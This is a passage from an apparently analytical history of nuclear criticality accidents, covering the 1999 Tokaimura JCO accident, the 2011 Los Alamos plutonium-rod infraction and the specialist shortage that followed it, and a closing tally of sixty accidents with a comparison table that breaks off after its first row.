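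The push for output also explains the extra vessels in the corridor in 1953 and the quicker cleaning in 1957. But other plants put production first too. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2006) notes that some plants restarted with minimal interruption after an accident, and that very long shutdowns became usual only from the mid-1970s. Managers at the Idaho plant let workers back in within five hours of the January 1961 accident.

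Secrecy towards other countries and other plants probably slowed the spread of remedies, but it does not explain why the engineer altered the log in 1960 or why the supervisor returned to the basement in 1968. The engineer hid an excess from colleagues in the same building, and the supervisor went back after a colleague who understood the danger had told him to stay out. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that policies encourage people to report their own mistakes, and that managers put learning ahead of punishment. A plant could adopt that policy without publishing anything. It might have prevented the 1960 accident, because the excess was known on 2 December, three days before the solution went critical.

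## Tokaimura, 1999: an unlicensed shortcut in a plant thought unable to go critical

In September 1999 a criticality accident at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, killed two workers. It was the first process accident to expose people outside the site to measurable radiation. McLaughlin and colleagues delayed printing the joint American and Russian review, which covers the seven Mayak accidents, so they could include it. The critical masses of uranium solutions had been public for decades, and a national nuclear research institute had laboratories in the same village. But the plant's licence was based on a finding that a criticality accident there was not possible.

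### The conversion building and the order for Joyo

JCO, a subsidiary of the Sumitomo Metal Mining Company, had three plants at Tokaimura, a village 120 km north-east of Tokyo. Two of them converted uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent for ordinary power reactors, and together could process 715 tonnes a year. The third, the conversion building, could process up to 3 tonnes a year at higher enrichments. According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999), it ran for about two months a year in total, mainly to supply Joyo, an experimental fast reactor at nearby Oarai.

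The order in September 1999 was for about 16.8 kg of uranium at 18.8 per cent enrichment, dissolved in nitric acid at 370 grams per litre. JCO would ship the solution elsewhere to be made into fuel. The plant had last done this kind of work about three years earlier.

In the licensed procedure, operators dissolved uranium oxide powder in a dissolving tank, in batches of no more than 2.4 kg of uranium. The solution then went into tall, narrow columns of favourable geometry, where nitrogen bubbles mixed it before operators drew it off into product containers. The building also had a wide precipitation tank, where ammonia turned dissolved uranium back into a solid at another stage, but orders for solution didn't require it.

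The solution had to be uniform throughout each lot of about 40 litres, which contained 14.5 kg of uranium. The batch limit was a sixth of that, so operators had to combine about six batches, and the columns were the only vessels where they could do this safely.

### From the dissolving tank to buckets, and from the columns to the tank

Operators first began dissolving the powder in open ten-litre steel buckets instead of the dissolving tank, which saved about an hour. JCO wrote this method into a company manual, which the IAEA dates to November 1996. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2000) dates it to 1997 and adds that operators had already been departing from the approved procedure for several years. The company's manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the manual, but the safety management division did not review it. Company spokesmen later told the media that JCO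 had not submitted the manual to the regulator because it knew the regulator would reject it.

Dissolving one batch in a bucket was unlikely to cause criticality. A batch contained 0.45 kg of uranium-235, little more than half the smallest mass that can go critical in water even at high enrichment. On the licensed route, columns controlled how much solution could pass into the precipitation tank. But an operator with a bucket could bypass the columns and pour solution into any vessel with an opening.

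In September 1999 the operators poured the solution through a funnel into the precipitation tank. The tank had a stirrer, and filling containers from it was much easier than from the columns, whose drain valve was only about 10 cm above the floor. Even the company's unapproved manual did not describe this step. The bucket method had been in use for years without an accident, an example of what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the rules because it has done no harm so far.

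### Seven batches in a tank meant for one

The tank was 450 mm across and 610 mm high and could hold about 100 litres.

| | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Volume at 370 g per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for one batch | 2.4 kg | 0.45 kg | 6.5 litres |
| Four batches, poured on 29 September | 9.6 kg | 1.8 kg | 26 litres |
| Six batches | 14.4 kg | 2.7 kg | 39 litres |
| Tank at the time of the accident | 16.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 45 litres |

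Seven full batches would have made 16.8 kg, but staff later recovered 183 grams from the flask the operators were pouring from, so slightly less went into the tank. The tank had stayed subcritical overnight with four times its limit in it, and it was still subcritical after six batches, about the size of a normal lot. The operators could see no sign that the seventh batch would make it go critical.

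In a tank this wide, 45 litres is about 28 cm deep. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that a cylinder of these proportions needs only about 10 per cent more uranium to go critical than a sphere. Their estimate of the critical mass agrees with the published curves for uranium solutions, so anyone who had looked them up could have seen that the tank was unsafe.

The same 45 litres would have been far below critical in the columns. In a pipe 15 cm across, for example, the liquid would stand two and a half metres high and have about 70 per cent more surface for neutrons to escape through than it had in the tank. A bare cylinder of highly enriched solution must be at least 21.5 cm across to go critical, and at 18.8 per cent enrichment the minimum is larger.

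The operators' ordinary work would have given them the wrong idea of the danger. Seven batches of ordinary reactor uranium, 16.6 kg at 5 per cent enrichment, contain 0.83 kg of uranium-235. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the 6.5 per cent enriched solution in a 1965 accident at Electrostal, a Soviet fuel plant, would have needed 1.6 kg of uranium-235 to go critical as a sphere surrounded by water. Pouring seven ordinary batches into the tank would therefore have been harmless. The liquid for Joyo contained nearly four times as much uranium-235 in the same volume, but it would have looked and poured much the same.

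### The morning of 30 September

Masato Shinohara stood on a short flight of steps and poured, while Hisashi Ouchi stood on the floor holding the funnel. Their supervisor, Yutaka Yokokawa, was at a desk a few metres away. At about 10:35, near the end of the seventh batch, they saw blue-white flashes, and the gamma-ray alarms sounded in all three plants.

Everyone left for the assembly point, but gamma radiation there was far above normal, so the staff moved to a more distant part of the site. Ouchi lost consciousness in the changing room within minutes and began to vomit. The ambulance arrived at 10:46. Its crew of three had no dosimeters, and nobody had told them that this was a nuclear accident. The ambulance did not leave for another hour, partly because people were discussing which hospital could treat the men.

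The alarms were not a criticality alarm system, and the site had no neutron detectors. This mattered more after the evacuation, because gamma monitors cannot easily distinguish a continuing chain reaction from the radioactivity left by one that has stopped. Only neutron measurements could show whether the reaction had ended, and the equipment had to come from other nuclear sites. The IAEA reports that the Japan Nuclear Cycle Development Institute took the first neutron readings at the site boundary at about five in the afternoon. They were around 4 millisievert an hour, five times the highest gamma reading, so the reaction was still going. McLaughlin and colleagues date a combined neutron and gamma reading of about 5 millisievert an hour to about two hours earlier.

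The authorities had also been slow to hear of the accident.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:35 | The tank goes critical |
| 11:19 | JCO reports the accident to the Science and Technology Agency, its regulator |
| 11:34 | JCO tells the village |
| 11:40 | Gamma radiation at the boundary reaches 0.84 millisievert an hour |
| About 15:00 | The mayor recommends that people within 350 metres leave |
| 20:10 | The last of 161 residents leaves |
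| 22:30 | The prefecture advises about 310,000 people within 10 km to stay indoors |
| 23:15 | Government officials decide to drain the water around the tank |

The mayor ordered the evacuation without advice from the national or prefectural government. His decision was consistent with the prefecture's guidelines, which called for evacuation if the dose might exceed 50 millisievert. At 5 millisievert an hour, someone at the boundary would have reached that level in about ten hours, and the reaction lasted for twenty. By the time he acted, people nearby had been exposed to the radiation for four and a half hours. The NRC notes that workers in a neighbouring lumber yard did not hear of the danger until about three o'clock.

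The advice to stay indoors had less to do with the dose. The reaction released only traces of radioactive gas, and the radiation directly from the tank fell quickly with distance. *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), by the Nuclear Safety Commission, the Japanese government's official advisers, puts the dose rate at about 1/80 of the boundary rate at 350 metres and about 1/14,000 at one kilometre.

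### Twenty hours of continuing reaction

The operators' doses and readings from a neutron detector at a neighbouring research site indicate that the solution went past prompt critical. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate from experiments that the first spike produced 4 to 8 × 10¹⁶ fissions, or 2 to 3 per cent of the total of about 2.5 × 10¹⁸. The power averaged about one kilowatt over twenty hours, roughly that of a small electric heater.

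The chain reaction lasted because the liquid stayed in place and kept losing heat, much as the metal assembly at Sarov had in 1997. A water jacket around the lower half of the tank normally removed the heat of the chemical reaction. Without cooling, 45 litres of solution at one kilowatt would warm by roughly 20°C an hour, which would soon reduce the power, so the cooling water probably helped to sustain the chain reaction. The water also reflected neutrons back into the solution, which raised k directly.

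Experts from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, which was in the village, calculated in about an hour that draining the jacket could stop the reaction. The same kind of calculation could have ruled out using the tank before the accident.

The pipes to the jacket ran outside the building, so nobody had to enter it. Starting at 2:35 in the morning, JCO employees worked in pairs for two or three minutes at a time. The plan limited each of them to 100 millisieverts. The first pair took photographs. Later pairs closed the feed valve and opened the drain, but only a little water came out. They then broke and cut the pipe. The power fell to about a quarter of its earlier level and levelled off, because some water remained in the jacket. They forced argon gas through the pipe to drive out the rest, and by about 6:30 the neutron readings had fallen below the detection limit.

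To keep the tank subcritical, staff pumped in 17 litres of boric acid solution through a long hose from a fire engine. JCO had no boric acid, so it came from a research site. The solution contained 425 grams of boron, about three boron atoms per uranium-235 atom. The hose led straight into the tank, whereas staff at Novosibirsk had relied on their plant's own long pipe.

### Doses inside and outside the site

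The table gives doses in gray equivalent, which counts neutrons more heavily than gamma rays because neutrons do more damage for the same absorbed energy.

| | Position | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisashi Ouchi | holding the funnel | 16 to 20 gray equivalent | died after 82 days |
| Masato Shinohara | pouring | 6 to 10 gray equivalent | died after 210 days |
| Yutaka Yokokawa | at a desk | 1 to 4.5 gray equivalent | left hospital after almost three months |

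Doctors gave Ouchi blood stem cells from his sister on 5 October. They found no matching relative for Shinohara, so they gave him stem cells from umbilical cord blood three days later. When Shinohara arrived at the specialist hospital, he was alert and complained of only mild nausea and a painful right hand, but his bone marrow was already severely damaged.

Dose estimates for the workers who drained the jacket depend on the method. Pocket dosimeters gave up to about 120 millisievert, which would have exceeded the planned limit. Measurements of radioactive sodium in the workers' bodies gave no more than 48 millisievert. Many people on the site had not worn film badges or had left them in the building, so investigators had to estimate their doses from where each person had been.

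The NRC's table of public dose estimates covers about 200 people. One received 24 millisieverts, four received 10 to 15, fifteen received 5 to 10, and the other 180 received less than 5. Seven men putting up scaffolding just outside the boundary received 5 to 20. The highest public dose is roughly what someone would receive in four and a half hours at the boundary, which suggests the delay before the evacuation accounts for much of it. None of these doses would cause immediate illness. The institute initially counted 436 people exposed, and a later count raised the total to 667.

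Contamination was slight. The highest concentration of iodine-131 in leafy vegetables near the plant was less than a fiftieth of the Japanese limit. Farm prices fell anyway, and JCO expected to pay at least $93 million in compensation. The IAEA thought this might be because many people mistook an accident that had irradiated its surroundings for one that had contaminated them.

### What the operators and managers knew

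Two of the three men had never run this process, and the third had only a few months' experience. JCO had no clear training or qualification requirements for the work, and the IAEA's team was told that the regulator had found no evidence in JCO's documents that its training met the legal requirements. According to the NRC, the operators "either did not know or did not heed" the special limits for 18.8 per cent uranium. Ignorance is more likely, because people who understood that the seventh batch might kill them would hardly have stood beside the tank to pour it, and they could have avoided the awkward valve in many safer ways.

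Managers had approved a manual without a safety review. They had also restarted a process after a three-year gap without checking the procedure or the operators. The NRC could not establish whether senior managers at the site knew of the departures from the approved procedure. Audits by the company and its parent had not stopped those departures.

Many accounts also blame cost-cutting. JCO faced strong foreign competition. Its profits fell sharply in the year before the accident, it laid off about a third of its workforce, and the order for Joyo came with a tight schedule. These pressures help explain why inexperienced people were doing the work. They don't explain the use of buckets, which was added to the manual two or three years before the accident and had started even earlier. The Nuclear Safety Commission found it hard to link the company's drive for efficiency to the accident, but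 presumed that the drive had weakened the employees' ethical awareness. It gives little evidence for this, and an operator who thinks a tank is safe has no ethical reason to avoid using it.

### The licence and the inspections

The Prime Minister approved the building's use for this work in June 1984, after a review by the Science and Technology Agency and consultation with the Nuclear Safety Commission. The safety review found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". No equipment malfunctioned in the accident, so in a sense it did not contradict this finding. But the finding depended on people keeping to the 2.4 kg limit, and the reviewers had concentrated on equipment design. They had no adequate description of the step in which operators redissolved purified powder and mixed a whole lot, although that step required more uranium in one place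 than a batch limit would allow.

Because a criticality accident was not considered credible, the plant was not required to have a criticality alarm, and the national plan for nuclear disasters left the plant out. JCO also did not specifically require criticality safety training for operators. The reasoning was circular, since an accident was implausible only if operators followed the rules, but the belief that it couldn't happen made it seem unnecessary to teach them why the rules mattered.

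Regular inspections might have exposed this. The NRC reports that the regulator had made none since 1992, when it moved its resources to other priorities. The IAEA mentions a visit in March 1995, but it concerned a change to a storage room and did not cover the process. In 1997, after a fire and explosion at another nuclear plant in Tokaimura, the regulator considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because JCO had reported no incidents. The absence of reports was weak evidence of safety, since JCO was unlikely to report a manual it was keeping from the regulator.

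An inspector could have found the buckets at any time after 1996 by comparing the company's manual with the licence. Catching workers using the precipitation tank would have taken much more luck, because the fatal operation began one day and ended the next morning. But an objection to the buckets would also have removed the easiest way to get solution into the tank.

### How the investigators explained it

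Three IAEA experts spent five days in Japan two weeks after the accident. They provisionally concluded that it had resulted primarily from "human error and serious breaches of safety principles", but said the causes needed much more investigation. The building was still too radioactive to enter, and they relied mostly on information from the Japanese authorities. Their conclusion describes what the operators did but doesn't explain why the operators thought it was reasonable.

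The Nuclear Safety Commission's final report in December identified problems at seven levels, from the operators' actions through the company's procedures and management to the licensing review and the lack of inspections. The committee's chairman said the accident had a simple direct cause but was far from simple to prevent. He also listed conflicts between desirable aims. For example, increasing safety reduces efficiency, and enforcing responsibility too strictly leads to cover-ups. The Commission wanted the industry to give up its "safety myth" and estimate risks instead. The report was fairly candid, given that the Commission had itself been consulted on the licence, but it was less precise about the Commission's own role. It said nobody could easily point out which part of the system should have been changed to prevent the accident, though the 1984 finding is a good candidate.

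The NRC's review attributed the accident to inadequate regulation, the lack of a safety culture at JCO, and poor training. It considered the training decisive, arguing that operators would in all likelihood not have taken the shortcut if they had known it could cause criticality. The argument is persuasive for Tokaimura, but training is less convincing as a general remedy, since Slotin knew that his assembly could go critical if his screwdriver slipped.

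The NRC also reviewed the Commission's seven causes and decided that none required a change to American rules. Some of its reasons are strong. American fuel plants had to have criticality alarms, inspectors checked them routinely, and resident inspectors worked at the two plants that handled highly enriched uranium. Special inspections after the accident found no serious problems. Other reasons are weaker because they amount to saying that American plants must have approved procedures, and JCO had one too. The NRC also had an interest in the answer, since the review was meant to decide whether its own oversight was adequate. A fatal accident at an American plant in Wood River Junction in 1964 had also involved an unlicensed shortcut into a wide tank.

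Specialists in human factors, who study how equipment and working conditions shape what people do, start by asking why the tank seemed the sensible choice. The height of a valve explains much of it. The licensed equipment was safe but awkward to use, while the unsafe tank mixed the solution well and was easy to empty. The NRC's summary of the Commission's interim report mentions design problems that led to "workarounds", and the final report recommends that designers assess how workable equipment is as well as how safe it is, but neither discusses the point at length.

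This explanation weakens the chairman's claim that safety and efficiency conflict. Columns with a drain valve at a convenient height would have been both safer and quicker to use, in line with Paxton's advice to make the proper way of working convenient. But the column design doesn't explain why nobody recognised the danger of the shortcut. The missing training and the licence finding explain that better. Better columns would probably have prevented this shortcut, and training would have protected against others as long as people remembered and applied it.

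A stronger remedy would have been a smaller or narrower tank, which would have stopped the operators whatever they believed. The batch limit allowed 6.5 litres of this solution, but the tank could hold about 100. The Commission recommended limits on both volume and mass for vessels whose shape does not prevent criticality. If the volume limit had been only another written rule, the operators could have broken it in the same pour.

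### The legal aftermath

Within three months Japan revised its law on nuclear materials and reactors to require periodic inspections of fuel plants and checks that operators followed their safety rules. It also passed a law on preparing for nuclear emergencies. The government revoked JCO's licence, and the company never resumed conversion work.

Police opened a criminal investigation soon after the accident. In March 2003 the Mito District Court convicted six JCO employees of professional negligence resulting in death. They included the former head of the plant and Yokokawa, the surviving member of the team. The court gave all six suspended prison sentences and fined the company one million yen. No official from the agency that licensed the building was a defendant.

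## Los Alamos since 2011: a near miss and a shortage of criticality specialists

Los Alamos National Laboratory knew far more about criticality than JCO did. It had measured many of the critical masses that other plants relied on, and in 2000 it published the joint American and Russian review. Three of its own workers had died in criticality accidents between 1945 and 1958. Yet in August 2011 a certified worker there broke three criticality controls to get a photograph. No chain reaction occurred. Within two years most of the laboratory's criticality specialists had left, and its director had halted work in the plutonium building.

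### Eight rods and a camera

Staff in the building, called PF-4, make and test pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. On 4 August 2011 they cast eight plutonium rods and moved them to another glovebox in the same room, where they would stay for a month or more. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Management Concern* (2011), the official account, describes what followed almost minute by minute.

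The second glovebox had two storage locations, with four rods in each. Lidded canisters kept the rods apart, and a length of angle iron wrapped in yellow and black tape marked the boundary between the locations. The project's lead engineer, who had permission to work in that glovebox, planned to hold up the rods one at a time for a photographer. On 11 August the photographer became free while the engineer was at lunch, and a researcher who did not have that permission started the photo session without her.

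He took the rods out of their canisters, which removed the first control. He moved four of them across the boundary to the others, which broke the mass limit. Then he used the angle iron to prop some of them up for the picture, which removed the barrier between the two locations. According to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, the plutonium was then roughly 25 per cent over the limit.

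The researcher was under no time pressure, and he had seen the limits posted on the glovebox but had not read them. He usually handled very small amounts in gloveboxes that each counted as a single location, and he had never encountered an angle-iron barrier. He had seen all eight rods together during the casting a week earlier, so he saw no harm in putting them together again. But limits applied to each location separately, and he was relying on his memory of a different glovebox.

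The laboratory had certified him to handle plutonium in 2007 and again in 2009. Each group tested its own people, and the quarterly check could consist of watching someone move one item correctly. The safety analysis counted the barrier as an engineered control, but it lay loose on the glovebox floor so that staff could clean underneath. Because anyone could pick it up, it was in practice an administrative control.

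### Putting the rods back

The lead engineer came in at about 2:15 p.m., recognised the problem and suggested that the researcher put the rods back while she alerted her manager. He did so, although the rules required them to stop work, keep everyone at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) away and leave the rods alone until criticality specialists had assessed them.

That rule goes against instinct, as Don Nichols, then a senior federal safety official, told the Center for Public Integrity. Hands and bodies reflect neutrons, as Slotin's did in 1946, so a subcritical arrangement moves further from critical when people step back. Reaching in adds reflection, and a slip can push two pieces together. In this case, the man who had misunderstood the arrangement also took it apart. The specialists later found the rods safe in their canisters, so no harm came of it, but nobody had checked beforehand that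 moving them was safe.

The rest of the response also went badly. The engineer's manager told her to let a casting operation in the same room run to completion. Some people in the room, including a technician who sat near the glovebox until managers arrived, did not learn of the criticality problem for 20 to 30 minutes. The operations centre contacted the specialists at about 2:35. They walked for ten minutes to a car park, searched its three storeys for their vehicle, drove five miles and arrived at about 3:15.

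Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's top criticality expert, said senior managers had delayed calling the specialists because they feared bad publicity. He remembered an assistant director phoning him about 90 minutes after the discovery. The official timeline doesn't support a delay that long, since the operations centre contacted his group within about 20 minutes and the journey took up most of the remaining time. The laboratory also notified the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), the independent federal body overseeing safety at the weapons sites, the next morning. Managers may still have wanted to keep the incident from the public, which heard nothing at the time.

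### How close it came

The Center for Public Integrity writes that a few more rods nearby would have caused a disaster. The official report contains no estimate of k, and neither do the two weekly reports by the Board's inspectors on the event. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending August 19, 2011* (Broderick and Davis, 2011) concentrates on the broken rules. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 23, 2011* (Broderick and Davis, 2011) calls the infraction "troubling" and describes the mass as significantly over the limit.

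If the mass limit allowed for a double batch, as such limits often do, an excess of 25 per cent would have left a wide margin. But the limit also assumed canisters and a barrier, and nobody had analysed eight bare rods lying together on the floor. "Near miss" is therefore a fair description of how the safeguards performed, but how close the rods came to criticality is unknown. Bowen's main worry was that three controls that looked separate on paper had all depended on one man reading one notice, and that once he ignored it, nothing would have stopped him from adding more plutonium.

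### The specialists leave

The shortage of specialists began before the photograph was taken. Until 2005 the laboratory's criticality programme was "expert-based", according to a staff report that Winokur (2013), the Board's chairman, sent to the Secretary of Energy. The programme relied on specialists' knowledge for safety, and many operations had no full written evaluation. A federal review that year found that this did not meet national standards. "We couldn't prove we were safe," Bowen told the Center for Public Integrity. The laboratory committed to writing an evaluation for every operation, which required more specialists than it had.

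In 2006 a consortium of three private firms and the University of California took over the laboratory. Two months later the Board concluded that the laboratory would have to more than triple its staff of ten criticality engineers. The director of high-hazard operations replied that the laboratory "does not believe an inadvertent criticality is credible". Japanese reviewers had reached much the same conclusion about JCO's plant. The next year the laboratory found that the amounts it had authorised for its plutonium vault could lead to a critical arrangement, and it stopped work in the building for a month.

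After the 2011 incident the laboratory replaced its certification of plutonium handlers with a course and examination, a practical demonstration and an oral board. Broderick and Davis judged this more credible than the old process. But in 2012 the criticality specialists began to leave, and Winokur's staff report describes an 18-month exodus. Bowen, one of the specialists, put the loss at 12 of 14. In April 2012 a group of Department of Energy experts reported that the specialists had lost trust in their managers.

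Bowen blamed an executive from one of the private firms. He said the executive kept telling him that the laboratory did not need a criticality safety programme and that replacing the team with the firm's own employees would make more money. The executive did not respond to the reporters. The consortium referred questions about him to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that runs the weapons programme, which did not address them. A former senior NNSA official had heard a similar account, and Nichols also attributed the departures to mismanagement. The breakdown of trust is well supported, but the evidence for the profit motive depends more on Bowen's word. The profit motive also can't explain the whole shortage, because the programme was already below standard when the university ran the laboratory alone.

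### The halt of June 2013

When the Board's staff visited in May 2013, the laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors. It estimated that it needed 17. Of the 419 operations in PF-4 that involved plutonium or similar material, 110 had no criticality evaluation.

Some of the newer evaluations had gaps of the kind that preceded accidents elsewhere. Several left out fires and earthquakes. One did not cover the possibility that a leaking cooling pipe could surround a container with water and fill it. Another assumed, without giving a reason, that nobody would put more than three containers together. A third relied on keeping hydrogen-rich materials away from the plutonium but did not require this, even though polyethylene, which is rich in hydrogen, was common packaging in that storage area.

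Operators usually worked from posted signs instead of written procedures, and container labels did not give the mass inside. The staff also found a container in part of a glovebox where no plutonium was allowed. This time the laboratory evacuated the room and called the specialists, as its rules required. Several handlers and production managers then argued that this was not an infraction, because the glovebox contained no liquid at the time. They may have been right that there was no danger that day, but accepting their argument would have let workers decide for themselves when a limit applied.

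The laboratory recorded 15 criticality infractions in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012 and one fewer than in 2011. The Board's staff suspected that the effect of the 2011 retraining was wearing off. Part of the rise could be due to closer inspection, since federal overseers found six of the 15.

On 27 June the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused the building's programme work. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013) attributes the decision to problems that reviews of procedures and criticality safety had revealed. Winokur's letter arrived more than two weeks later. In reply, Held (2013), the acting head of the NNSA, called the pause a precaution and wrote that about a fifth of the evaluations still needed updating, mostly for lower-risk work.

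### A restart at the pace of the specialists

The laboratory planned to resume about 300 operations one at a time. For each, staff had to walk through the procedure to check that workers could follow it as written, add the criticality limits to it, correct the signs and labels, and get approval from senior management. In November 2013 McMillan delegated the authority to approve some work with up to 520 grams of plutonium, roughly its minimum critical mass in water.

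The specialists' workload was "generally rate-limiting resumption", according to a laboratory status report that NNSA (2013) sent to the Board. The laboratory borrowed qualified people from two other national laboratories and brought back retirees to train new staff. An expert group had estimated that hiring and qualifying enough analysts would take three to five years. Critical masses were still recorded in handbooks and computer programs, but the laboratory was short of people who could walk into a room, work out what might go wrong there, and turn the physics into a limit that an operator could follow.

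McMillan also appointed a six-person team to study the infractions, largely in response to the Board's letter (Davis, Verhaagen and Plaue, 2014, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending January 10, 2014*). The team reviewed 40 incident critiques from 2013 and examined 11 in depth. It named five root causes: the loss of specialists, weak management commitment, unclear responsibilities, a failure to raise standards of operation, and poor systems for finding and fixing problems. Earlier reviews had identified many of these problems.

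In May 2014 the Board objected to a plan to restart higher-risk work without new criticality evaluations, as ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Concerned About Los Alamos Plutonium Restart* (2014) reported. Los Alamos was then the only site whose criticality programme the Department of Energy rated inadequate, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 29*. Y-12 at Oak Ridge had 71 infractions in the same fiscal year but earned an adequate rating for its response. Infraction counts are a poor way to compare sites because a site that inspects more thoroughly will find more infractions.

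By May 2015 Los Alamos had more than 60 unresolved infractions, some of them months or years old. Several involved unidentified liquids in process equipment, according to an inspection report reproduced in *Safety Culture, Incidents, and Issues at LANL* (2025) by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group. The Windscale accident occurred when an unidentified layer of liquid went critical. The Department of Energy was still reviewing the restart in January 2016, according to its *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016).

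Los Alamos received a rating of adequate but needing improvement for fiscal 2015, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 18*. A year later it was the only one of 24 sites that did not meet expectations, and it had broken criticality rules three times as often as the other 23 combined. In June 2017, four years after the pause, it still could not resume purifying plutonium in solution. It made sense to be slowest in restarting this work, because all but one of the known process accidents had involved liquids. In 2013 the laboratory estimated the cost of closing the building at up to $1.36 million a day in lost work, and that amount would probably have paid a specialist for several years.

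The laboratory declined to answer the Center for Public Integrity's questions and deferred to the NNSA, whose top safety official said of the laboratory's managers, "They're not where we need them yet." Earlier that year, a laboratory spokesman had said it had added staff and training and introduced rigorous new controls, according to the Santa Fe New Mexican (2017). Ernest Moniz, Secretary of Energy until January 2017, said the lapses had contributed to the decision to open the laboratory's contract to competition. He also thought the laboratory had begun to improve in 2016.

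### More pits and a depleted Board

On 18 August 2017 a casting crew in PF-4 moved plutonium without the checklist that the procedure required every time. O'Neill, in *NNSA*, reports the agency's position that the amount was well within safe limits and criticality was never a risk. That may well be correct, but after six years of new training and rewritten procedures, workers were still departing from them.

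In 2018 the Board's staff concluded that the laboratory could safely continue its existing work if it fully applied its controls. DNFSB's *LANL Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* adds that workers still did not always follow signs and procedures, and that plans to produce more pits would make improvement harder.

Those plans have become more urgent, though their deadlines have slipped. A law passed for fiscal 2015 required the capacity to make 30 pits a year by 2026 and 80 by 2027. The requirement is now at least 30 a year by 2030, and the laboratory may have to make up to 80, according to KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026). PF-4 now runs around the clock, which means more movements of plutonium, more new handlers and more changes for the specialists to evaluate.

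In the summer of 2026, the Board publicly warned about fire. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that a glovebox fire in June was the fourth preventable one since 2023, and that most gloveboxes in PF-4 lack the automatic fire suppression they should have. The Board had also warned that glovebox sprinklers could themselves cause criticality, according to a February 2024 trade-press report listed in the Los Alamos Study Group's chronology. Engineers therefore need a criticality analysis before they can install the fire protection.

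The Department of Energy reports to Congress each year on its dealings with the Board, most recently in *FY 2025 DOE Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). The Board's staff counted the missing specialists in 2013 and told the Secretary of Energy, but the Board has since shrunk. In January 2026 it was waiting for nominations to fill its empty seats, although its inspectors had written 249 weekly reports in fiscal 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*. By August it had one member out of five and could not issue formal recommendations, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) on the campaign site nuclear-news. The site also claims that the Department is denying the Board's inspectors access to weapons facilities, including Los Alamos. That claim is less certain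 than the vacancies, which the Board had acknowledged.

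## What the accidents have in common, where they differ and what reduced them

No chain reaction followed the infractions at Los Alamos since 2011, so they don't count as criticality accidents. The accident record contains only the cases in which every barrier to an unintended chain reaction failed. McLaughlin and colleagues counted 60 such accidents up to the end of 1999, and the American Nuclear Society still counted 60 in June 2006. The 2006 count doesn't rule out a later accident.

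### Sixty accidents

The dates and places that McLaughlin and colleagues list give these totals:

| | Process plants | Experiments and research reactors |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 22 | 38 |
| Up to 1956 | 1 | 18 |
| 1957 to 1970 | 17 | 16 |
| 1971 to 1999 | 4 | 4 |
| In the United States | 7 | 26 |
| In the Soviet Union or Russia | 13 | 6 |
| In other countries | 2 | 6 |
| Deaths | 9 | 12 |

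In the plants, 21 accidents involved solutions or slurries and one involved plutonium ingots. The American Nuclear Society says liquids were so common because water and organic liquids lower the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for criticality, and because liquids leak and flow to unexpected places. No accident involved dry powder, and none happened in storage or transport. McLaughlin and colleagues think that storage is simple enough to control easily, and that transport rules require much wider margins than would be practical in a working plant.

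Eighteen of the plant accidents happened in rooms where people worked without shielding, and those accidents caused all nine of the plant deaths. Three of the other four accidents were at the shielded Idaho plant. The October 1959 accident there produced 4 × 10¹⁹ fissions, about 40,000 times as many as the Windscale accident, and killed nobody. Slotin died from a burst of only 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions.

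According to the American Nuclear Society, everyone who died in a plant accident was within about a metre of it, and the 36 or more people with significant exposures were within about five metres. The five-metre figure is probably too low, because the Atomic Energy Commission reported that several people who received about 3 to 4 sievert at Oak Ridge in 1958 were 5 to 15 metres away.

Of the 38 other accidents, 33 involved critical assemblies and five involved working reactors. The Society writes that some protection, such as shielding or distance, was available in all 38, but Daghlian and Slotin had neither. The twelve deaths came from eight accidents. Three of the dead were the crew of SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho. In January 1961 one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand, and none of the three survived to explain why.

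### Four gaps between a correct theory and a safe operation

The physics was known in every case. For the plants, McLaughlin and colleagues checked this by reconstructing the accidents. They took the reported mass and volume of the fissile material, used measured curves to work out how much its shape had raised the critical mass, and compared the result with published critical masses for spheres. In the 1959 Idaho accident, for example, 30.9 kg of uranium-235 lay in a wide, shallow pool. That shape needs about 25 times as much uranium as a sphere, so the pool was equivalent to a sphere of

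30.9 kg / 25 = 1.24 kg

which is about what the published measurements predict. Eighteen of the 21 accidents that they could reconstruct agreed with the data. Two more agree once neutron reflection from the surroundings is included, and in the last, at Seversk in 1961, the amount of uranium was uncertain by 30 to 40 per cent. The comparison is too rough to exclude a small surprise, but no accident required any new physics.

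Even when the theory is correct, an operation can be unsafe for four reasons. The data needed to apply the theory may be wrong or missing. The people doing the work may not know the theory. They may know it but be mistaken about the situation they are applying it to. Or they may understand the danger and break a safety rule anyway.

The table covers all 22 plant accidents and eight accidents among trained experimenters. "Yes" in the second column means only that accounts of the accident don't trace it to ignorance of criticality.

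| Accident | Physics known to those present? | State of the material known? | Safeguard that failed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, August 1945 | yes | yes | steady hand | none (a slip) |
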